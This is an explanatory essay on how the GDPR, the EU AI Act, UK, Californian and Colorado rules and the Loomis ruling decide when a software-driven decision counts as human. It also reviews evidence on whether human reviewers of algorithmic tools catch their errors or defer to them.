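People whom software unfairly rejects for a job or a loan often have no claim for damages. Data protection law may still entitle them to know that software made the decision, to get an explanation and to have a person reconsider it. But several of these rights apply only to automated decisions. If an employer could make a decision count as human by having somebody click "confirm", applicants would lose those rights even though the software still chose who got an interview.

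Suppose an outside vendor's software scores every job application at a large company and recommends refusing the weakest. A recruitment officer must confirm each refusal before it goes out, and she confirms 98% of them, in under a minute each. Whether the law treats these refusals as hers varies from place to place and usually depends on facts the applicant cannot see.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

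Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

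The word "solely" seems to let an organisation escape all this by adding a human, which European data protection authorities tried to prevent in guidelines they revised in 2018. A reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, so routinely applying an automated profile without influencing the result is not enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating certain drivers' accounts. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

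In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), avoided the question of what the human did. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

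The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

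Under this reasoning, the decision happens at an earlier stage, in which no bank employee takes part, so it does not matter how carefully the employee reads the file. The CJEU's main argument for it was that people would otherwise be left without an explanation of their score. SCHUFA would not have to give one, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at its scores.

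A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, called it less clear that a score is a decision and pointed out how much the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending. That description shows only that scores and refusals nearly always matched, not that the scores caused the refusals. Low scores and refusals could match just as closely if bank staff read every file and refused people because of their heavy debts.

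Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that sell scores as well as the businesses that act on them. The CJEU read the article as a prohibition in principle, so a vendor can break it even if nobody objects. The vendor needs one of the three exceptions, but it may have no contract or even contact with the people it scores. National law might authorise the scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision was adequate, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

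A vendor's legal position can also depend on how its customers use its product. Suppose it sells the same score to two banks. One treats the score as a minor factor, and the other refuses everyone below a cut-off. The score could be an automated decision at the second bank but not at the first. The vendor could forbid customers to rely on the score so heavily, but that term would be poor evidence of how they used it if their records showed that they relied on it heavily anyway.

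The vendor's position in the recruitment example is similar to SCHUFA's. If the company had built the software itself, the argument would be weaker, and a court would have to examine what the officer does. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved in OQ's case, whereas a company that both scores and refuses applicants has the information needed to explain the result.

### The explanation a person can get

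If a court classifies a decision as human, the applicant can lose the right to an explanation that was at issue in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency cited trade secrets when the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain the assessment. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency still told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, declined to act.

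CK went back to court, where an expert thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency's explanation also appeared not to match the facts, because it suggested that she was creditworthy when the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The agency could not just send a complex formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A national court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data. For example, an applicant could learn that he would have passed without a two-year employment gap, and could then explain that he had been caring for a parent. A company that believes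 the explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The right can be slow to enforce. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won in the Austrian court. The right also covers only decisions that meet the Article 22 test, so an employer has a reason to argue that its officer made the decision. The EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation that would be harder to avoid, because it will apply even if a human was fully involved. It will cover people significantly affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including recruitment software.

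### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions.

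The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved back towards the existing text. Its April note to delegations, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that kept the prohibition. Its June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), preserved one of the Commission's changes, under which an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Where several automated methods worked equally well, the organisation would have to use the least intrusive one.

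The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 applies.

A broader contract exception might reduce the use of nominal reviewers. If an employer could openly automate its refusals, it would have less reason to pay an officer to confirm them, and it would have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked. Applicants might prefer a careful review after a refusal to one lasting under a minute beforehand. But they would have to request it, and few probably would, since UnitedHealth patients seldom appealed their denials.

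### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. The Act does not define how much involvement is meaningful, but ministers can make regulations about it.

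The classification now has different consequences in the UK and the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy. A British employer can generally automate its refusals if it informs applicants, lets them comment, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information. An employer that wrongly calls its refusals human may therefore be denying applicants safeguards they are entitled to.

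The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026. According to a summary published by Chambers, a legal publisher, the regulator expects a human in recruitment decisions to be actively and genuinely involved, able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and authorised to change the outcome. The officer in the example could have the opportunity and authority to change decisions but hardly ever use them, so the requirement to be "actively and genuinely" involved matters most in her case.

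In the ICO guidance's example of a premium based on a risk score, the score counts as profiling and setting the premium counts as the automated decision, provided no human is meaningfully involved. In the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, the score itself was the decision. British courts can consider that ruling but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Brexit. The UK test may therefore put more weight on what the employer's officer does and less on the vendor.

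Employers have had little settled guidance. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Final guidance was due in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to consider, is not expected to take effect until 2027 (Mondaq, *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*).

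### California's reviewer

California's privacy regulator adopted a more detailed test in 2025. Its rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. The rules count a person as involved only if she

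- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to tell people about it in advance, explain on request how it was used, and in many cases let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

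An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, which is closer to the CJEU's idea of a lender drawing strongly on a score. Under that wording, the rules would still have applied to an employer whose trained officer had read the file, if the score carried great weight in her decision. The final version emphasizes the officer's work instead. This gives employers clearer instructions, but a reviewer who meets all three requirements may still defer to the tool, as many trained professionals did in the experiments.

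### Influence on the outcome

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit, from the rules for high-risk AI if they pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, a system must be intended for a limited role. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that sorts job applications by language could qualify.

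The provider makes this assessment before selling the system, and must document it. The assessment therefore concerns the system's intended purpose, which does not change if an officer later defers to the system. This could leave some influential tools outside the rules. For example, a summary of each application might count as preparation, yet an officer who reads only the summary could miss a qualification that would have changed her mind.

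However, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if they fall in one of the listed areas. Software that scores job applicants on their likely performance profiles them, so its provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that a human makes the final decision.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 set an even broader test. It covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, helped in making the decision and could change the outcome. A recommendation to refuse an applicant would easily qualify, even if a careful officer rejected half of them. People who received an adverse decision would have had a right to reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the Act from February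 to the end of June 2026 so they could revise it, so its original wording may not reflect what Colorado employers must do today.

A broad test makes it pointless to hire someone merely to click "confirm", since the applicant's rights do not depend on that person's involvement. But it also means an employer gains no legal benefit from improving its human review, and owes the same notices whether the reviewer spends ten seconds on a file or an hour.

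### Loomis and the score that must not be determinative

U.S. courts have faced the same problem in sentencing. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores put Loomis at high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

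Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The scores also described groups of offenders, not him individually. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it does not settle the question by itself. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence, and the report must warn of the tool's limitations.

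These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that an offender cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually impose prison instead, so a score that influences the first decision will often influence the second. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet. People with high risk scores often have long criminal records, which a judge could cite whether or not the score had changed her mind.

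The judge who sentenced Loomis said that he had used the risk scores to corroborate his own view and would have imposed the same sentence without them. Nobody could check this, because he had already seen the scores and people may not notice when a number has influenced their estimates. Judges could leave a better record by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the report's risk section. If the final sentence was the same, the score was probably not determinative. A judge who raised the sentence, for example from four years to six, would have to explain the change.

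Researchers can also look for influence across many cases. Suppose a tool labels everyone with a score of eight or more as high-risk. Offenders who score just under and just over that line should be very similar, so a jump in sentences at the line would suggest that the label affects judges. Albright used a related comparison for bail in Kentucky. But such a jump would show only that the label made a difference in some cases, so Loomis could not learn from it whether the label affected his own sentence.

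### The officer who confirms 98% of refusals

Several of these tests would probably treat the recruitment officer's refusals as automated, or apply regardless of what she did. *Loomis* concerns criminal sentences, so it would not govern a hiring decision, but its standard is included for comparison.

| Test | Evidence that would matter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Her authority and competence; whether she considers the whole file; whether she influences results | Automated, unless a minute is enough for a real review |
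| SCHUFA | How often a low score leads to refusal; any cut-offs or instructions to follow the score | The vendor's score is probably a decision in itself |
| UK Act | Active involvement before the refusal goes out; how far it rests on profiling | Probably automated |
| California | Her training in reading scores; the information she opened and analysed; her power to change the result | Automated if she looks only at the score |
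| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system's intended purpose; whether it profiles applicants | High-risk, whatever she does |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Whether the recommendation assists the decision and could alter it | Covered, whatever she does |
| *Loomis* standard | Written reasons that would support the refusal without the score | Could pass if she records such reasons |

The 98% figure alone doesn't show that the officer is rubber-stamping the software's recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommended refusals, she reverses 20. Suppose a careful second reader who had not seen the scores would have reversed 50. If all 20 of the officer's reversals are among those 50, she has corrected 40% of the software's mistakes. If she picked her 20 at random, she would correct only one on average. An investigator would have to reread a sample of the files to distinguish between these cases.

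Her speed is also ambiguous. In less than a minute she can see that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but she can hardly compare ten years of varied experience with the demands of a senior post. The company could check its logs to see whether she opens the applications and takes longer over difficult ones. If she spends 40 seconds on every application, however complex, she is probably not reading most of them.

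The company could measure the software's influence by hiding its recommendations for a random sample of applications. The sample should mix people whom the software would refuse with people whom it would accept, so that the officer cannot guess what it recommended. If she refuses 98% of the first group without seeing the recommendation, her usual agreement reflects her own judgment. If she refuses only 60%, the recommendation accounts for about 38 of every 100 refusals in that group. This test would be much stronger evidence than a signature. It would also be harder to fake than the figures a regulator might otherwise look at, such as agreement rates and time spent per file. An employer could change those without adding any judgment, by telling its officer to reverse a few more refusals or to leave each file open for three minutes.

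An applicant cannot run such a test because he sees only one refusal with a person's name on it, while the employer and the vendor hold the approval rates, logs and scores. The GDPR partly makes up for this by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so an employer that says a person made its refusals should have evidence of what that person did. But someone has to ask for the evidence, and an applicant who believes that a person read his application has little reason to.

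## Do duties to keep a human in the loop work?

Lawmakers worried about automated decisions often require a person to review them. They expect the reviewer to catch the tool's mistakes, but she can also overrule the tool when it is right. Review therefore makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between provider and deployer. *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

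Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed its wrong instructions. The provider also controls only some causes of the bias. It can design a clearer screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour and what happens to her if she disagrees with the tool. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but it sets no minimum time per case.

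Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who monitors a system and steps in when it goes wrong may protect people better than someone who is formally part of every decision. But it is hard to specify how effective the oversight must be, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

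None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Under the new dates, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The regulation also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on smaller ones. They kept the requirement to train people who oversee high-risk systems.

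California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on that ground, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve requests, so the law requires a clinician for the decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient. But a clinician with two minutes per case and a target to meet may still follow the software's recommendation.

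### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software. Others required that officials have discretion to overrule it, and the most demanding called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies depend on.

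Restrictions on solely automated decisions invite people to rubber-stamp the machine's output. American judges do often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool would release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so their discretion introduced a bias of its own. Policies on meaningful human involvement expect the reviewer to understand the tool. Yet explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and in one experiment people were worse at detecting errors when the model was more transparent.

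Green also argues that these policies do harm, because the promise of human review makes a bad tool seem safe to adopt. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigation, although the chief has admitted the system is wrong 96% of the time. More careful officers could have prevented this arrest, but they would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches to use the system safely. The people who chose the tool had more control over that error rate than the officers did.

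Some evidence is more favourable to human review. Green cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44% when someone had reviewed them. The gap suggests that even mediocre review can remove many errors if the tool is bad enough, although staff may have reviewed different kinds of case, and a process that is wrong 44% of the time is still indefensible.

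### When review reduces errors

Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors fixes 20 decisions. If she also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct outputs, she spoils 28.5 on average, so 58.5 decisions end up wrong instead of 50. She rarely overrides a correct output, but there are so many of them that she still introduces more errors than she fixes.

Review reduces the number of errors if

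e × d > (1 − e) × f

where e is the tool's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. Rearranged, the condition is

d / f > (1 − e) / e

If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is about 13 times as likely, which is enough only if the tool is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

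| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she fixes | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

In the table, she behaves the same way however accurate the tool is. In practice, she would probably override a very accurate tool less often, so she would fix fewer errors and spoil fewer correct outputs. Real reviewers can also be much worse than she is at telling good advice from bad. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode 44% of wrong advice and 32% of correct advice with one interface. At those rates, review would help only if the tool was wrong more than 42% of the time.

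The count also treats every error as equally serious. If each error she fixes would have done twice as much harm as each one she adds, her 20 corrections prevent more harm than her 28.5 new mistakes cause.

Lawmakers can make human review more effective by choosing which outputs a person must check. Suppose an insurer's tool denies 100 of 1,000 requests for treatment, 30 of them wrongly, and also approves 20 requests for unnecessary treatment. If the same reviewer reads only the denials, as SB 1120 requires, she corrects 12 of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns about two of the right ones. Errors fall from 50 to about 40, and she reads a tenth of the files.

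### What the reviewer is for

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles lawmakers might intend, including correcting errors, taking over when a system fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, accepting blame, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. These roles require different powers. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, but a person can explain a result just by understanding it, and can take the blame without any power at all.

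Laws seldom specify what role the human reviewer should play, which makes it hard to tell whether the reviewer is succeeding. A benefits officer who reverses almost none of a tool's refusals, but meets each applicant and explains the reasons, may be poor at correcting errors and still give people something they value. A legislature could reasonably accept a few more wrong decisions in return for that, but it should say so, because an agency that believes its officer is catching errors has less reason to improve the tool. Crootof and colleagues found the reviewer's role unclear in the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act, whose oversight rules seemed to aim at both preventing errors and protecting dignity.

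They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker hears that software handles unusual cases badly and adds a person, expecting the strengths of both. But the combination has weaknesses of its own. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards against accidentally transferring steering control between stations. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had it. The Navy found the captain at fault and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related criticism, that UK and EU law focuses on arrangements that may not achieve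 their aims and can leave people taking the blame for failures outside their control.

### What effective oversight depends on

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by 20 researchers from law, psychology, computer science and other fields, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In its framework, an overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and enough time for the intervention to work. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

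The evidence is strongest that human overseers need information, at least in the sense that they fail without it. Dutch tax officials could not check a fraud score that came without reasons. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an instrument showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the reactor core. The operators then took steps that uncovered the core. Greater vigilance would hardly have helped them, because they were acting on what the instruments showed. But experiments with AI explanations suggest that adding information does not reliably prevent failure.

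A reviewer needs at least enough time to open the file. Beyond that minimum, experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people defer more when hurried. Having too little to do can also be a problem, as Bainbridge warned.

A reviewer needs authority to correct decisions, but having it does not ensure that her corrections are good. American bail judges have all the authority a reviewer could need, yet most of those whom Angelova and colleagues studied used it badly.

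A reviewer may also not want to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experimental study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make simulated hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

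Better motives might not have been enough, because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines the results as a whole and can have the tool retrained. A duty that provides only for real-time oversight relies on the person least able to detect discrimination to catch it.

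Skill may be the hardest condition to maintain, because using the tool can erode it. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The study compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

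If AI did cause it, a reviewer who was competent when the tool arrived may become steadily worse at checking it. Suppose the reviewer in the table starts catching 30% of errors instead of 40%. If the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the benefit of her review falls from 13 decisions to three. Article 26 requires competent overseers but does not require them to keep practising without the tool.

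### Taking choices away from the reviewer

If reviewers often choose badly, a designer could remove the bad choices. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, participants whose support system left them only one option decided faster and crashed less often than the others. Those with two or four options did no better than those with all six. The single-option restriction was also the one that made people feel less responsible.

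The safety gain arose because the support system never removed the right action in the nine emergencies that counted towards accuracy, so participants with a single option did well by following the system. A real tool would sometimes remove the right action, and the overseer could not then restore it. Participants could reject every option offered, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

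Leaving people two options was enough to keep them feeling responsible, but Faas and colleagues warn against offering a choice in name only, such as one sensible action and one that nobody would pick. They argue that this should not count as oversight under the AI Act. They also question whether the law should require an overseer at all if a system becomes safer only when she has no meaningful choice. The experiment cannot settle that question because it did not include the situation in which an overseer is most useful, when the tool is wrong and she can still intervene.

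### Duties that could be tested

A deployer can appoint an overseer in name only. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this satisfies Article 26. Gaube and colleagues accept that compliance is difficult to test because regulators lack clear criteria. But deployers can measure d and f, the two rates that determine whether review helps, and a law could require them to. Under a similar proposal from Green, a government agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and win public approval before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

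One way to measure d is to plant errors. Airports already test security screeners this way, with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them, a method called threat image projection. A hospital could similarly add false marks to a few scans, if it corrected them before anyone treated the patient. The estimate would be rough at first. If a reviewer caught 20 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. The hospital would also need to include cases in which it knew the tool was right, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

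Override rates are easier to collect, and the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can formally meet this requirement and still be useless as evidence of oversight. For example, an entry showing that an officer clicked "confirm" at 10:42 does not show what she had read or whether the output was correct. Regulators could also do harm by treating a low override rate as a failing in itself. Green points out that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign of automation, which encourages overrides even though people's overrides tend to make decisions worse. A useful log has to link the output and the reviewer's response to what later turned out to be true.

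Allegheny County makes staff justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This probably prevents some careless overrides, but it also makes justified ones harder. Similarly, Beck and colleagues required workers to type corrections, which discouraged them from rejecting wrong figures as well as right ones.

Green is more hopeful about having reviewers record a first judgment before they see the tool's advice, and cites experiments in which this improved decisions. These recorded judgments are also better evidence than an override rate, because they show how often the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. But a full first reading takes about as long as working without the tool, so a deployer could require it only for a random sample of cases, which would also give reviewers some unaided practice. The AI Act's rule that two people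 must confirm a biometric match also depends on each person judging independently. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. A second reviewer who cannot see the first one's answer has less opportunity to do that.

Limits on workload are the easiest of these duties to inspect. EU aviation rules normally require airport screeners to take a break after studying a continuous flow of X-ray images for 20 minutes. Crootof and colleagues recommend learning from US railway regulation, which requires the designers of automatic train-control systems to keep the operator actively involved, warn her before she has to act and avoid overloading her with information. They acknowledge that such detailed rules are expensive and may be harder to justify where mistakes do not kill people.

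Railway companies must also write down what they assume about human performance, so that they can later compare it with experience. A hospital could do the same with little effort. If it recorded, when buying a bleed detector, that it expected its radiologists to catch 40% of the detector's errors, it could test that figure with planted errors a year later. If they caught only 15%, it would have reason to change the procedure.

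## Do tools that inform rather than recommend keep judgment with the user?

Besides using workload limits and planted errors, designers can change the tool's output so that it reports what it found and leaves the user to work out what to do. They hope the user will then think harder about the case and notice when the tool is wrong.

### An experiment with crisis calls

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this directly in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so the same emergency could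 involve a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another.

Some participants decided alone. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version was even-handed, and the researchers had trained the other to suggest calling the police far more often for African-American and Muslim men. Half of the advised groups saw prescriptive output, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other half saw descriptive output, which either flagged the call for risk of violence or showed no flag.

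The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, comparing African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary did not mention.

| Participants and callers | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
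| Others, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

A ratio of 1 means race or religion made no difference. If a clinician would call the police for 40% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 means she would call the police for about 51% of African-American men in the same situation. Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differed significantly from 1, and clinicians were about as susceptible to those recommendations as everyone else.

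Adam and colleagues also measured how far people followed the advice. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds that a clinician called them were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When the same model only raised a flag, the odds ratio was 0.87, not a detectable effect. For the other participants, the ratios were 3.82 for recommendations and 0.99 for flags.

The evidence is therefore strong that flags have less influence than recommendations, but less consistent that they reduce discrimination. For clinicians judging African-American men, the ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.12, but the 95% intervals (1.06 to 2.25 and 0.76 to 1.65) overlap so much that the drop could be due to chance. The drops for Muslim men are larger and more convincing.

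It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the wording. Participants who got recommendations saw one with every call, while those in the flag groups often saw nothing, so the flags may have been easier to ignore. The researchers acknowledge that stating each man's race openly may have put participants on their guard and hidden biases they would show at work.

Participants saw only one line of output, so the model's age hardly matters to this comparison. But current language models usually also give reasons. A flag followed by three persuasive paragraphs about why the caller seems dangerous could influence people as much as a recommendation, and the experiment did not test that.

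### Descriptions that people follow anyway

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from tools that described a case without recommending an action. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, the pathology experts saw an estimated share of tumour cells, and the breast-imaging residents saw a risk of cancer. All three kinds of output led some people to make mistakes.

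The hotline participants may have resisted the flags because they could judge the risk of violence for themselves by reading a short summary. A junior radiologist looking at a difficult mammogram is less able to check the tool's description against her own judgment. If she accepts it, the action may follow almost automatically. A doctor who believes that a scan shows a bleed will withhold t-PA whether or not the software recommends it.

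In other cases a description leaves the user a choice. Zeiser gives the example of a tool that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. The doctor and patient can still decide, based on what they value, whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. A descriptive tool therefore narrows the attributability gap, in which a decision expresses values the user never endorsed. It does not close the gap, because its makers have already decided what to measure, which data to collect and which errors to tolerate. Zeiser cites a test in which commercial systems that classified gender from photographs made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, largely because the training data did not represent them well. Better data would have helped, but someone would still have had to decide what counted as fair representation.

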